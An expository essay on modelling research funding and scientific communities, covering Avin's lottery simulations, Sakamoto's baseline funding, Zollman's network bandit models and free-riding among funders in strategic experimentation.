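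Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson showed in 2015 that a community whose members all follow a single rule, called "swarm", can outperform a mixture of follower-like and maverick-like agents. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, considers this comparison unfair because a swarm agent on a hillside has a 1.5 to 3 percent chance of sensing the direction of the summit, while the other agents never sense it.

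Alexander and colleagues also doubted that results from smooth landscapes carry over to rugged ones, where similar projects can differ greatly in value. Sakamoto replies that an innovation usually leads to a series of similar publications, which would not happen if a small change to a project could ruin it. In a 2017 paper, Samuli Pöyhönen modeled a landscape between smooth and rugged, on which each visit uses up part of a project's value. In that model a mixture of research strategies can help the community.

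Ruggedness also affects whom researchers should copy. Suppose a project consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, which allows about a million projects. If the value of each choice depends on several of the others, the landscape has many summits. A hundred researchers each improve their own project one choice at a time, and every few rounds they can copy somebody they know. If they all copy the best project they know of, they improve quickly but soon settle together, often on one of the lower summits. If each instead copies a randomly chosen project that is better than their own, they improve more slowly but end up with better projects on average, because the community explores several regions before it settles. This benefit is less reliable when they copy every round, because they then have too little time to explore variations on each new project.

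A funder that always picks the top-ranked proposals resembles the community that copies the best, while one that draws lots among all proposals above some standard is closer to the other community.

### Adding a funder

In all these models, scientists work on whatever they choose. Avin objected in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* that there are far more projects and aspiring researchers than anyone can pay for, so funding agencies largely decide which projects happen. Avin's simulation adds a single central funder.

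The simulation starts with a random landscape that has one hill for every 100 projects and one scientist for every 200. A landscape of 100 by 100 projects has about 100 hills and 50 scientists. Each scientist holds a grant lasting two to seven years. When the grant ends, the scientist completes the project, which adds its value to the community's running total, and then proposes the most valuable of the neighboring projects. These scientists join a pool of candidates with newcomers, who propose projects at random points on the landscape. The funder selects roughly one in five candidates, enough to replace the grants that have just ended, and the others leave the field for good. The process repeats for 50 simulated years.

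Avin compared five rules for choosing among the candidates:

| Rule | Who gets the grants | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| best | The candidates whose projects really are the most valuable today | An ideal that no funder could achieve |
| best_visible | The most valuable projects among those similar to past or present work | Peer review |
| lotto | Candidates drawn at random | A pure lottery |
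| oldboys | Everyone who already has a grant, and no newcomers | The most conservative policy possible |
| triage | Half by best_visible, half by lot among projects too unfamiliar to assess | Peer review plus a fund for risky work |

The difference between best and best_visible is what the funder can see. In the standard version, the funder can judge a project only if somebody has worked within two steps of it. Each scientist therefore makes 21 projects visible, and with one scientist for every 200 projects, the funder can at first see about a tenth of the landscape. Since newcomers arrive at random points, a funder using best_visible initially rejects about nine in ten of them without comparing their merits.

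The value of projects also changes over time. A completed project loses all its remaining value. When a project worth at least 70 percent of the maximum succeeds, it lowers the value of similar projects, and a new hill appears at a random place to represent a new avenue of research. Avin ran some simulations with only the first of these changes and others with all three.

### When the lottery wins

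On landscapes of 100 by 100 projects and larger, the lottery accumulated more value than best_visible. Triage did well too, and Sakamoto ranks it first among the rules that a real funder could follow. When the only change was that completed projects lost their value, the all-knowing rule did best. With all three changes on large landscapes, it did no better than the lottery or triage, allowing for random variation. Each total is an average of only five runs, which is enough to detect a large gap between a lottery and peer review but not to rank two rules with similar totals.

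Perfect knowledge of value probably helps so little because the funder ranks proposals one at a time, without considering where its other grantees are working. It can therefore send many scientists to the same hill, where one major discovery reduces the value of all their projects. *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, which presents an earlier version of the model, suggests this explanation for a related puzzle, its finding that best_visible did worse than oldboys on a small landscape.

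Avin's lottery outperforms a funder that judges each proposal separately and picks the best-looking ones. It has not been tested against a funder that deliberately spreads its grants, as Kitcher's philosopher-monarch would, so its success does not show that a lottery is better than deliberate diversification. Avin left a rule for spreading grants to future work and doubted that a real funding scheme could measure diversity well enough to use one.

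The earlier version also shows how much the size of the landscape can matter. With 50 by 50 projects, the three realistic rules did about equally well, with the lottery slightly behind because it ignored useful information. With 500 by 500, the lottery was far ahead, because new hills tended to appear where the funder could not see them. But the number of scientists grows more slowly than the number of projects, so the larger landscape is also more thinly populated.

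Avin's later version keeps the density of scientists constant. He still explains the lottery's advantage by saying that a large landscape leaves more to explore relative to the size of the community, but at constant density the number of projects per scientist is the same on a landscape of any size. Chance may account for part of the difference. At that density, a landscape of 50 by 50 projects has only about a dozen scientists, and five runs with so few scientists might not reveal a real difference between the rules.

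The results also depend on how far the funder can see. On a landscape of 150 by 150 projects, the lottery beat best_visible when the funder could see two or three steps from known work. Triage still beat best_visible at four steps (about 29 percent of the landscape visible from the start) and at five (about 38 percent).

Avin defended a range of two steps with evidence that reviewers give low scores to highly novel proposals. If neighboring projects share 50 to 70 percent of their content, projects two steps apart share 25 to 50 percent. For three steps, Avin gives 6 to 25 percent and concludes that reviewers would hardly ever fund such a project. But multiplying the shared fraction over three steps gives about 12 to 34 percent, so some projects at that distance might still be fundable. The main result still holds, because the lottery remains ahead at three steps.

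A public agency might prefer peer review even if it finds less in total, because a lottery could produce too many embarrassing failures. Avin therefore compared the value of individual grants. When only completed projects lost value, best_visible offered a better guarantee of minimum quality. With all three changes, most of that advantage disappeared. Best_visible also renewed the same people's grants more often. Avin sees this as a weakness, since newcomers are freer to work on neglected topics. But the model can't be used to measure what a funder loses by dismissing experienced people, because every scientist in it is equally skilled and nobody gets better with experience.

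The model also favors the lottery by placing new avenues of research at random. If they usually opened up close to the discoveries that led to them, a funder relying on visible merit would find many more. Avin acknowledges that these changes favor bringing in new people and calls for research on their frequency and size.

Bedessem (2019), in *Should we fund research randomly?*, questions whether many projects are too unfamiliar to assess. Research projects have technical, experimental and theoretical connections to work in other fields. In 1941, for example, George Beadle and Edward Tatum studied how genes relate to enzymes by using a mold, which they grew without certain vitamins that food companies wanted to measure. A project that puzzles a panel of geneticists may therefore make sense to someone in another discipline. This supports giving the funder a longer range of vision, though Bedessem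 does not measure how long it should be.

Bedessem would rather have researchers, and perhaps members of the public, vote on projects. A single fund would then draw on many people's judgments. But it might support fewer approaches than a small panel does, because the money would go to the projects with the most votes. Bedessem accepts that some rare subjects could disappear.

### Where newcomers come from

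Random newcomers are an important source of variety in Avin's model. Scientists who fail to win a grant leave immediately, and their replacements can have projects from anywhere on the landscape. Sakamoto objects that most new scientists train in existing laboratories and start with similar projects. Avin also omitted baseline funding, a modest sum that every researcher receives without competition. Many researchers already receive such funding through block grants to their institutions.

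Sakamoto's simulation has 20 scientists and 50 units of money per round, and a project costs one unit on average. The funder divides a share p of the money equally among the five scientists who found the most in the previous round. The rest is shared either by five scientists drawn at random (a lottery) or by all 20 (baseline funding). A scientist who does no research for two rounds in a row is replaced. With probability q, the replacement comes from another discipline and starts at a random point. Otherwise, the replacement starts where one of the current scientists is working. Sakamoto averaged 1,000 runs for each combination of settings, compared with Avin's five.

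If all newcomers are outsiders (q = 1), Avin's general conclusion holds. The community does best when the funder awards about 60 to 80 percent of the money by competition, and how it distributes the rest makes little difference. If no newcomers are outsiders (q = 0), the best policy depends on the alternative to competition. A lottery wastes money, so awarding everything by competition works better than combining the two. When the alternative is baseline funding, a competitive share of 60 to 80 percent works best at first, and one of 20 to 40 percent works best in the long run.

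Between these extremes, Sakamoto compared baseline funding with the lottery after 50 rounds, using the best competitive share for each. Baseline funding was clearly better when fewer than about 20 percent of newcomers were outsiders. Above that, the lottery was slightly better.

The reason is that baseline funding keeps people in the field for longer. Consider a scientist in a worthless region who can't win any competitive money. Let N be the number of scientists, M the number who share the noncompetitive money, and R the total budget. The probability that this scientist does no research in a given round is

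α = 1 − M/N + (M/N)e^(−(1 − p)R/M)

and, if two idle rounds in a row end a career, the expected number of rounds before the scientist leaves is

(1 + α)/α².

If the funder awards 40 percent of the money by competition, α is about 0.75 under the lottery and 0.22 with baseline funding. The scientist can expect to last about 3 rounds under the lottery and 25 with baseline funding. Three rounds are rarely enough to cross a valley and find another hill. In a closed discipline, the scientist's replacement starts next to somebody who is already there, so the community gradually loses its variety.

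Sakamoto also simulated an established discipline in which new hills appear as the old ones run out. The results were similar. Baseline funding did better when fewer than about 10 percent of newcomers were outsiders, and the lottery did slightly better above 20 percent. Switching from baseline funding to a lottery cut the rate of discovery by more than half in some closed disciplines, but never raised it by as much as 15 percent in open ones. A funder that doesn't know how open its field is should therefore favor baseline funding.

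The weak point is the assumption that a grant of any size is useful. With 40 percent of the budget going to competition, each scientist's baseline grant is 1.5 units, while each lottery winner gets 6. If a project needed at least 3 units to start, the baseline grants would achieve nothing, and only the lottery could support an unfashionable project. Sakamoto concedes that equal shares would be ineffective if very small grants allow no research. This problem of critical mass, again, will matter more in fields that need laboratories than in those that need mostly time and salaries.

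A young field that recruits most of its researchers from elsewhere resembles the open discipline. In such a field, making sure that some of the money does not depend on past success matters more than choosing between a lottery and baseline funding.

### Models closer to real research

Avin and Sakamoto both had to invent their landscapes. Harnagel (2018), in *A Mid-Level Approach to Modeling Scientific Communities*, calibrates a landscape model of research funding with data from scientific publications and from empirical studies of peer review. Harnagel argues that such "mid-level" models can inform policy better than models that show only how something might happen.

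The peer-review data are especially relevant to Avin's result, which depends on how well reviewers can judge unfamiliar work. Publication data are a less complete guide to the landscape because they cover only projects that somebody carried out. If funders have avoided part of a field for decades, it will have few publications from which to estimate its value.

Another model replaces the landscape of projects with a map of research domains. Sobkowicz (2017), in *Utility, Impact, Fashion and Lobbying*, gives each domain an appeal V, which is the sum of its usefulness to society, any excitement about recent discoveries, and the success of its lobbyists. If n scientists work in a domain, its share of the total budget is

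Vn/(sum of Vn over all domains).

Within each domain, the funder awards grants by a lottery that gives senior scientists better odds. A domain's share of the budget, however, increases with its number of scientists and its appeal. If two domains have equal appeal, and 90 scientists work in one and 10 in the other, the larger domain gets 90 percent of the money. If the larger domain also has twice the appeal, it gets 95 percent.

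Some new scientists go straight to the most appealing domains, and some of those who fail to get grants move to the most appealing neighboring domain. In a small version of the model, the fashionable and well-lobbied domains had attracted many more scientists than their neighbors after ten years. A second version, which uses a map of real research topics and UK Research Council data for 2007–2016, reproduced features of the British research community surprisingly well, according to Sobkowicz. A lottery at the last stage therefore adds little variety when fashion has already determined the size of each domain's budget.

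### One funder or several

None of these simulations has several competing funders. In the models of Weisberg and Muldoon and of Thoma, scientists need no funding, while Avin, Sakamoto and Sobkowicz each model a single budget. Avin and Sakamoto vary the rule for distributing it, and their results show that a single funder can explore under some rules. In Avin's model, for example, the funder supports more varied approaches when it stops judging proposals and switches from best_visible to a lottery.

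Avin's model has one funder, but some effects of replacing it with five can be inferred. Five lotteries that draw from the same pool of candidates are equivalent to one large lottery. Five merit-based funders that share all their information and take turns choosing would select the same projects as a single one. If each funder knew only about its own grantees' work, the five would probably spread their grants over more hills, but a project too unfamiliar for any of them to assess would still get no money.

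Five funders would search more of the space if their rules differed. If four chose projects by visible merit and the fifth drew lots among unfamiliar projects, the result would be a form of triage, with 20 percent of the money allocated by lottery. A single funder could adopt the same policy and also coordinate its grants so that they didn't all go to the same hill.

The landscape models assume that everyone would agree on the value of a result once they saw it, so they leave out what may be the best reason to have several funders in a preparadigmatic field. Funders who disagreed about the value of results would place the landscape's peaks at different projects, and one could reasonably fund a project that another considered worthless.

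## Learning from colleagues' results in more and less connected communities

In the landscape models, a scientist who tries a project learns its value at once. Real results are noisier, so a treatment that works for 60 percent of patients can fail for eight of the first ten. A researcher who sees only those ten will probably abandon it. Whether the whole field does too depends partly on how many people see the bad result and whether anyone keeps testing the treatment.

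Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces two machines with different, unknown payout rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it, so each play is a choice between learning more about the machines (exploration) and playing the one that seems best so far (exploitation).

### Gamblers who watch each other

In *Learning from Neighbors*, the economists Bala and Goyal (1996) put many such gamblers in a network. In each round, everyone plays the option they currently think is better. They then see their own results and those of their neighbors, the gamblers they are linked to, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For simplicity, Bala and Goyal assume that nobody plays the worse-looking option just to learn about it, and that nobody tries to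 infer from a neighbor's choice what that neighbor may have seen elsewhere.

Kevin Zollman turned the gamblers into scientists and the machines into research methods. In the 2007 version, which Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, describes, everyone knows how well the old method works, so using it teaches them nothing new. Say that it succeeds half the time. The new method's success rate is either slightly higher, 0.5 + ε, or lower by the same amount, 0.5 − ε. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better and tests it if that belief is above one half. If a scientist and their neighbors get s successes in n trials of the new method, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is better by

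((0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε))^(2s − n).

The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures. If nobody tests the new method, the exponent is zero and beliefs stop changing. So once everyone in a community has gone back to the old method, they stay with it forever, even if the new one is better.

Zollman compared three networks. In the complete network, every scientist sees everyone's results. In the cycle, the scientists form a ring and each shares results only with their two neighbors. The wheel is a cycle in which one scientist is also linked to everyone else.

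### One round by hand

A small example shows how sharing results can do harm. The old method's true success rate is 50 percent and the new one's is 60 percent. Scientists A, B and C each try the new method ten times and get 2, 6 and 6 successes. To keep the arithmetic simple, each scientist drops the new method if it succeeded in fewer than half of the trials they have seen. The table compares a group in which all three share their results and a group connected in a line, A–B–C, in which A and C don't see each other's results.

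| Scientist | Own successes | Seen if everyone shares | Seen in the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 14 of 30 (47%): drops it | 8 of 20 (40%): drops it |
| B | 6 of 10 | 14 of 30 (47%): drops it | 14 of 30 (47%): drops it |
| C | 6 of 10 | 14 of 30 (47%): drops it | 12 of 20 (60%): goes on |

If everyone shares results, they all permanently abandon the new method, even though it is better. In the line, C keeps testing it. If C continues to get six successes in every ten trials, B will have seen 26 successes in 50 trials after the third round and will return to the new method. A sees B's results but not C's, and returns after the sixth round.

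A result as bad as A's comes up only about once in 80 sets of ten trials, but milder bad luck can also make all three drop the new method. If they all start on it, they all drop it after one round about 10 percent of the time when everyone shares results, and about 4 percent of the time in the line.

Scientists who start with different beliefs can also all abandon a better treatment after sharing misleading results. In Zollman's own example, four researchers think the new treatment is better with probabilities 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two test it. Each gets a mildly discouraging result that is 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse. After all four have heard both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 0.46, so nobody tests the treatment again. Had that researcher seen only their own result, their estimate would have been about 0.56 and they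 would have run another experiment. If the new treatment is better, both results will be discouraging 16 percent of the time.

Bala and Goyal had found an extreme case of the same problem. They imagined infinitely many people in a line, each of whom sees the person on either side and starts out favoring a new option that really is better. This society is certain to settle on the new option eventually. Adding a "royal family" of five people whom everyone can see makes failure possible. If all five fail on their first attempt, everybody sees five failures and at most three successes nearby, and with moderately optimistic starting beliefs the whole society gives up on the new option at once. When the new option succeeds 60 percent of the time, the chance of five failures is about 1 percent.

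### Reliability and speed

Real communities are finite, so Zollman simulated small ones, with 10,000 runs for each network. A run ended in failure when everyone had gone back to the old method, and in success when everyone was more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one was better. At every size tested, up to about a dozen scientists, the cycle succeeded most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the cycle.

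He then tried every possible network of three to six scientists. Density, the share of possible links that exist, best predicted success, with less dense networks doing better. How unequally the links were distributed made no difference, so the wheel's poor performance comes from its many links rather than its center. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any link would have split the community in two. The five fastest networks had all or nearly all of the possible links.

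Six-person networks succeeded in roughly 80 to 90 percent of runs, so the choice of network changed the success rate by less than ten percentage points. The slowest network took at least three times as long as the fastest. Zollman left the choice between speed and reliability open because it depends on how harmful delays and permanent mistakes are.

Sparse networks do better because fewer scientists see each disappointing result. After a disappointing round, about four times as many scientists changed methods in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one scientist was still testing the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable one to have no one testing it in the next round. Zollman later called this benefit transient diversity, meaning that a community tests several options for a time before settling on one.

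### Ulcers and stubborn scientists

Zollman (2010) uses peptic ulcer disease as a historical example. From the late nineteenth century, doctors had some evidence for each of two explanations of ulcers, bacteria and excess acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that biopsies from more than 1,000 patients showed no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. According to Zollman, most researchers then abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with success, but he could not get his results published and was eventually fined. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that the bacteria cause most ulcers.

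Palmer's study was large and convincing, and the reports that contradicted it were small, so the field could have been misled without anyone being careless. Zollman suggested that the field might have done better if fewer people had read the study, or if more of its readers had stubbornly kept their earlier views.

The history of the ulcer case may not support this account. A later digital analysis of the medical literature concluded that Palmer's study did not play the crucial role philosophers had given it, and that clear historical cases of harm from too much communication may be hard to find. The ulcer case therefore illustrates the mechanism well but is poor evidence that it operates in real science.

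Zollman tested stubbornness in a second version of the model, in which scientists had to estimate the success rates of both methods, 0.5 and 0.499, from batches of 1,000 trials. Each began with an estimate and a degree of confidence in it, as though they had already seen a certain number of trials. The cycle again did best when this imaginary evidence was slight, but the complete network did best when that evidence could amount to several thousand trials per method, because its members no longer settled on a method too early and had plenty of evidence to correct each other with.

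The cycle did badly when its members were stubborn. They saw so little evidence that many communities still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Sparse links and stubborn beliefs each prolong the testing, and together they can keep a community from ever settling. A field whose members hold strong and differing convictions therefore has reason to share results widely.

### Where the effect disappears

Zollman gave his two methods success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, and believed that other rates would not change the ranking of the networks. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a much wider range of values and found that the advantage of sparse networks often disappeared. With ten scientists and batches of 1,000 trials, the cycle led by less than two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 percent of the time,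 and had no lead when it succeeded 52.5 percent of the time or more.

The reason is that misleading results become rarer as the gap between the methods grows. If the better method's success rate is 0.501, about 46 percent of batches of 1,000 trials will by chance contain fewer than 500 successes, making the better method look worse. If the rate is 0.525, only about 5 percent will. Misleading batches are then too rare to mislead a whole community, and a sparse network only delays the right answer.

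Larger communities also need the protection of sparse connections less, because they collect more data. In communities of 100, with Zollman's original success rates, scientists in the complete network found the better method in 99.12 percent of runs, and those in the cycle found it in every run. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network, and few people would accept that delay to remove an error rate of less than 1 percent.

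The benefit of fewer links between scientists is largest when the community is small, the samples are small and the options are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues observe that it is odd to respond to a shortage of good data by letting people see less of it. They prefer that scientists keep testing both options for a while, or that the community require a set amount of evidence before it drops one. Either remedy prevents a hasty decision without hiding results. Their criticism is persuasive as a guide to policy, but the effect is still relevant to young fields, which tend to be small and short of data.

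Removing links from an already sparse network does not always improve results. In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) varied the size of the community from 3 to 96 members and measured what share of them ended up preferring the better method. After 2,000 rounds, the sparsest networks did best only in communities of eight or fewer. In communities of 12 or more, the networks that did best after 2,000 rounds had about 35 percent of the possible links, and those that did best after 10,000 rounds had about 20 percent. With fewer links, news of good results spread too slowly.

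In their results for 48 scientists, nearly 80 percent on average chose the better method in both the sparsest networks and fairly dense ones. In the sparse networks, close to that share was right in almost every run, while in the dense ones everybody was right in about three runs out of four and everybody was wrong in the rest. An allocator who needs at least one group to be working on the right method should therefore prefer the sparse community, even though the averages are the same.

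Whether more links help also depends on how the scientists behave. Rosenstock and colleagues point to two models in which more links are better, one by Kummerfeld and Zollman, whose scientists often test the option they think is worse, and one by Holman and Bruner, in which some participants are only trying to push their own view. Borg, Frey, Šešelja and Straßer gave their scientists arguments to exchange as well as results. A scientist who hears why Palmer's stain might have missed the bacteria is in a better position than one who hears only that he found none. According to Zollman's 2025 review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Borg and colleagues found that the value of communication depends on how the scientists share information and on whether they will pass on criticism of their own position.

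More careful reasoning by individuals does not fully solve the problem. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) simulates cooperative, truth-seeking agents who process information perfectly, and finds that unrestricted exchange can still make the group's beliefs less accurate.

### Practical ways to keep options open

Modelers have found many other ways to prolong testing. Zollman's review lists strong initial opinions, subgroups that ignore each other, and a tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. These help simulated communities with hard problems but bring little benefit on easy ones, because individuals can solve those alone. Most of them delay agreement, and Zollman adds, citing Wu and O'Connor, that some are especially likely to leave a community polarized.

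Few of them could serve as policies. An allocator can't ethically encourage scientists to disregard colleagues from a marginalized group, even if a model predicts that somebody will learn more. No one can set a profession's bias to just the right level, either. Secrecy also puts other scientists at a disadvantage. In simulations where a small group reads everyone's results but keeps its own to itself, as companies often do, the other scientists have less evidence and so test more options. The secretive group learns the most from this, while the others get poorer results when they test methods that turn out to be worse.

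A funder can direct money more easily than it can direct what scientists believe. It can pay a few groups to continue with a method that most scientists have given up on, and stop when the evidence is good enough. This works even if scientists are neither stubborn nor ill-informed. In a simple version of this policy from decision theory, most of the money goes to the option with the best record and a small share goes to the others, and that share shrinks as results accumulate.

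### What happens when people play

Experiments with real groups have produced conflicting results. Most use a search task like those in the landscape models instead of a bandit problem, so they test the general idea that slower communication preserves variety, but not Zollman's model.

The clearest result in favor of sparse networks comes from Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics for eight pairs of competitions. Each group had ten members in seven of the pairs and 20 in the last. Participants chose which variables to include in a predictive model. In one task, for example, they predicted a large company's weekly sales using any of 14 variables, which gave 16,384 possible combinations. In each of 15 rounds, they could add or remove a variable or copy someone else's whole model. Half the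 groups were complete networks, in which everyone saw the four best models in the group. In the other half, each person saw only the models of four neighbors.

After the first round, the complete networks' average model was 69 percent better than the sparse networks', because 64 percent of their members had immediately copied the best one available. But the sparse networks found the better final model in all eight pairs, by an average of 20 percent. They reached the best possible model in four of the eight, and the complete networks never did. People in the two kinds of network explored equally often, but those in the sparse networks were more spread out while exploring, and their groups tried 36 percent more distinct models.

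Eight wins out of eight is unlikely to be luck, but the design favored this outcome. People could explore only one variable at a time, and whenever a change made their model worse, the software reversed it. They could therefore get stuck on a mediocre model and escape only by copying someone else's. Brackbill and Centola chose these rules to represent workplaces that demand constant improvement. Researchers who can accept a temporary setback, or start again somewhere else, have less need to be shielded from their colleagues' successful results.

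Mason and Watts had found the opposite in 2012. They had groups of 16 people search a map for oil, and compared eight networks. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* reports that the networks that spread information faster did better. Everyone had three neighbors, so the networks had the same number of links but differed in how many steps separated people. This result doesn't directly contradict findings from comparing sparse and complete networks, but it counts against the idea that slower spread is better in itself. Zollman's review lists the experiment among studies that found benefits from limiting information, which is hard to reconcile with the experiment's main result.

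Derex and Boyd (2016) asked groups of six to discover increasingly complex compounds in a virtual laboratory. *Collective minds* reports that some groups worked with all six members in contact, while others worked as three pairs and exchanged members twice. The groups of pairs reached more advanced compounds. According to *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*, the most advanced compounds required combining two separate lines of discovery. Fully connected groups tended to follow one line together, which left them without a second line to combine it with. The task is almost designed to reward separation followed by exchange. It would be a good model of a field whose rival approaches turn out to be complementary, as the two light reactions of photosynthesis did, but a poor model of a field in which one approach is simply right.

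*Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* revisited experiments and simulations of this kind and found that the best network under some conditions could be the worst under others, and that chance affected the outcome as much as the network did. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how people copy. In the simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, either fast or slow networks could perform better, depending on the rule agents used to learn from others.

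### From scientists to funders

A link in these networks means that one scientist sees another's results. The networks don't include funders, and adding funders does not add or remove links. For example, one foundation can support laboratories that hardly know of each other, and the grantees of five foundations can all meet at the same conference.

A funder affects how much the links matter. Suppose that A, B and C work in a line as before, but all depend on one funder, which adds up their results and moves everyone to the method with the better record. The funder sees 14 successes in 30 for the new method and ends support for it. C has seen 12 in 20 and would like to continue, but has no money. The methods that get tested are then the same as they would be in a complete network. Five funders who consult the same advisers and act on the same pooled estimate have the same effect.

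Five funders resemble a sparse network only if each judges mainly by its own grantees' results and perhaps those of one or two others. Even then, a single funder with all the evidence can do better, as long as it does not act like the scientists in the model. It could commit to paying for 100 trials of the new method before judging it. If the new method succeeds 60 percent of the time, the chance of it succeeding in fewer than half the trials would then be less than 2 percent, compared with about 10 percent after 30 trials. If it succeeds only 40 percent of the time, the 70 extra trials would produce about seven fewer successes than the old method would have. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend this rule of gathering sufficient evidence before judging. It is much easier for one funder to adopt than for five who each hope that another will pay for the unpromising trials.

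A sole funder might not keep to such a rule. After 14 successes in 30, its staff would have to defend spending most of the planned money on a method that now looks worse than the old one. With several funders, nobody has to win that argument, because testing can continue as long as one of them remains unconvinced that the new method is worse.

Zollman's second model suggests a less clumsy way to achieve this than keeping funders ignorant of each other's results, since the complete network did well when its members began with strong and differing opinions. Funders could publish everything they learn and still disagree about how much evidence it takes to change their minds. If they held strong opinions and also kept their results to themselves, they would risk disagreeing endlessly, as happened in the cycle network with stubborn members.

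A dominant funder can also influence others as the royal family does. If every smaller funder watches its grantees and reacts to their early failures, one unlucky set of projects could end support for a line of work. Experimental participants seem to be vulnerable to something similar. In one experiment, they guessed from private information and then saw their neighbors' guesses. Large networks with a few highly visible members were more likely to hold on to a wrong consensus.

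Funders often see each other's grants but not the evidence behind them, which creates a different danger that economists call an information cascade. Zollman explains it with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three and then announces which color they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth, have drawn two blue and one red, and have heard three people announce red. The first must have drawn at least two red, which cancels out your evidence, and the second makes red more likely. You announce red, and so does everyone after you, so a long row of announcements may rest on two or three people's draws.

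A foundation that joins four others in backing a popular approach may likewise be contributing money but no independent judgment. More communication would fix a cascade, because people who showed each other their marbles would soon get the answer right. In the bandit model, by contrast, people already see each other's results and go wrong because they all respond to them in the same way.

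## Incentives to explore, and when independent actors explore too little

The scientists in Zollman's model never test a method just to learn about it. Actors with more foresight would sometimes test the worse-looking method, because the result might help them later. The result helps everyone who sees it, but only the actor who runs the test risks a worse outcome. Each actor would therefore rather let somebody else go first, which is the strongest formal argument for a coordinator.

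### What a planner would do

Suppose a funder can support an established method, which yields results worth 3 units a year, or a new one, which has a 20 percent chance of yielding 10 units a year and otherwise yields nothing. A one-year trial would show whether the new method works. Its expected yield in that year is only 2 units, so a funder who considers only that year would never try it.

A planner also counts the later years. If each year's results count for 10 percent less than those of the year before, a permanent yield of 3 a year is worth 30 in total and a yield of 10 is worth 100. A planner who tries the new method gets 100 with probability 0.2. Otherwise the planner loses a year and returns to the old method, which is then worth 27. The trial is therefore worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 27 = 41.6, well above the 30 from keeping the old method.

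The Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins, expresses the value of an uncertain option as a single number. It is the guaranteed yearly payment that would leave a planner indifferent between taking that payment forever and trying the option first, with the freedom to switch to the payment later. For the new method, the index M satisfies

10M = 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 9M

so M is about 7.1, compared with an expected yield of 2. The difference is the value of what the planner may learn. Even if the new method had only a 5 percent chance of working, its index would be 3.4, and the planner would still try it. With several uncertain options, the best policy is to work on the one with the highest index, update that index after each result, and switch when another option's index is higher.

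This rule requires the options to be independent, so that work on one reveals nothing about the others. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, give the example of an employer trying out teams of workers. The rule fails there because one worker's performance reveals something about similar candidates, and because teams can share members. Research methods often overlap in the same way. A planner could still find the best policy in principle, but the calculation would be much harder.

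### Why independent funders wait

Suppose there are two funders, each of which can see the other's results and cares only about its own grantees' output. If one runs the trial, the other can still collect 3 this year and learn the answer without running it. Waiting is then worth 42.6, compared with 41.6 for running the trial. If both wait, they both learn the answer a year later.

When identical funders can't agree on who should go first, each may in effect choose at random. In the equilibrium where they do, the chance that nobody runs the trial in the first year is 21 percent with two funders and 38 percent with five.

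Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, analyzed this problem for many players who keep learning from noisy results. They found an "encouragement effect" that works against free-riding. A player may run extra tests now because good results would lead others to test too, and the first player could then learn from their results.

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps 2004, published in 2005) uses a simpler model in which the amount of lost exploration can be calculated. Each player divides one unit of resources between a safe option, which yields s, and a risky one. If the risky option is good, it yields g on average, in lump sums that arrive at random times. If it is bad, it yields nothing. A single success therefore shows everyone that the option is good, and until one arrives, the players' shared probability p that it is good keeps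 falling. One of the paper's examples is health authorities in different jurisdictions deciding how many patients should get a new drug.

If N players cooperate, they should all use the risky option until p falls to

p* = µs/((µ + N)(g − s) + µs)

and then all abandon it. Here µ is the rate at which the players discount the future divided by the rate at which a good option produces successes. A larger N lowers the threshold because more people benefit from each discovery.

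Let s = 1, g = 2 and µ = 1. These values would fit funders who discount the future by 10 percent a year and a good method that produces a breakthrough about once in ten years on one funder's full budget. A funder that looked only at immediate returns would stop funding the method when the probability that it is good fell to 1/2. A forward-looking funder alone in the field would stop at 1/3, and a planner controlling five such budgets would stop at 1/7. Five separate funders that each care only about their own grantees' successes also stop at 1/3, the same point as the lone funder. The table shows the results when the method starts with even odds of being good.

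| Who decides | Probability at which testing stops | Chance of abandoning a good method |
|---|---|---|
| One funder with all five budgets | 1/7 | 17% |
| Five funders that value everyone's successes equally | 1/7 | 17% |
| One funder with four of the budgets, and one small funder | 1/6 | 20% |
| Five equal funders that value only their own successes | 1/3 | 50% |

The five self-interested funders also test slowly. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each spends only about 3 percent of its budget on the risky method once p has fallen to 40 percent, while a lone funder would still spend its whole budget on it. Repeated failures would lower p from 50 to 40 percent in about ten months under the planner, but would take more than six years to do so under the five funders.

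The second and third rows show where the argument for merging funders is weak. Free-riding depends on funders having separate interests, so merging funders that already want the same thing gains nothing in this model. Absorbing the last small funder into a dominant one also gains little, because the dominant funder already receives most of the benefit of what it learns.

### Ways around free-riding

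The model of Keller and colleagues has no encouragement effect, because after the first success nobody has anything left to learn. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) considers a case in which a success is only suggestive. The encouragement effect then returns, but the players still explore inefficiently.

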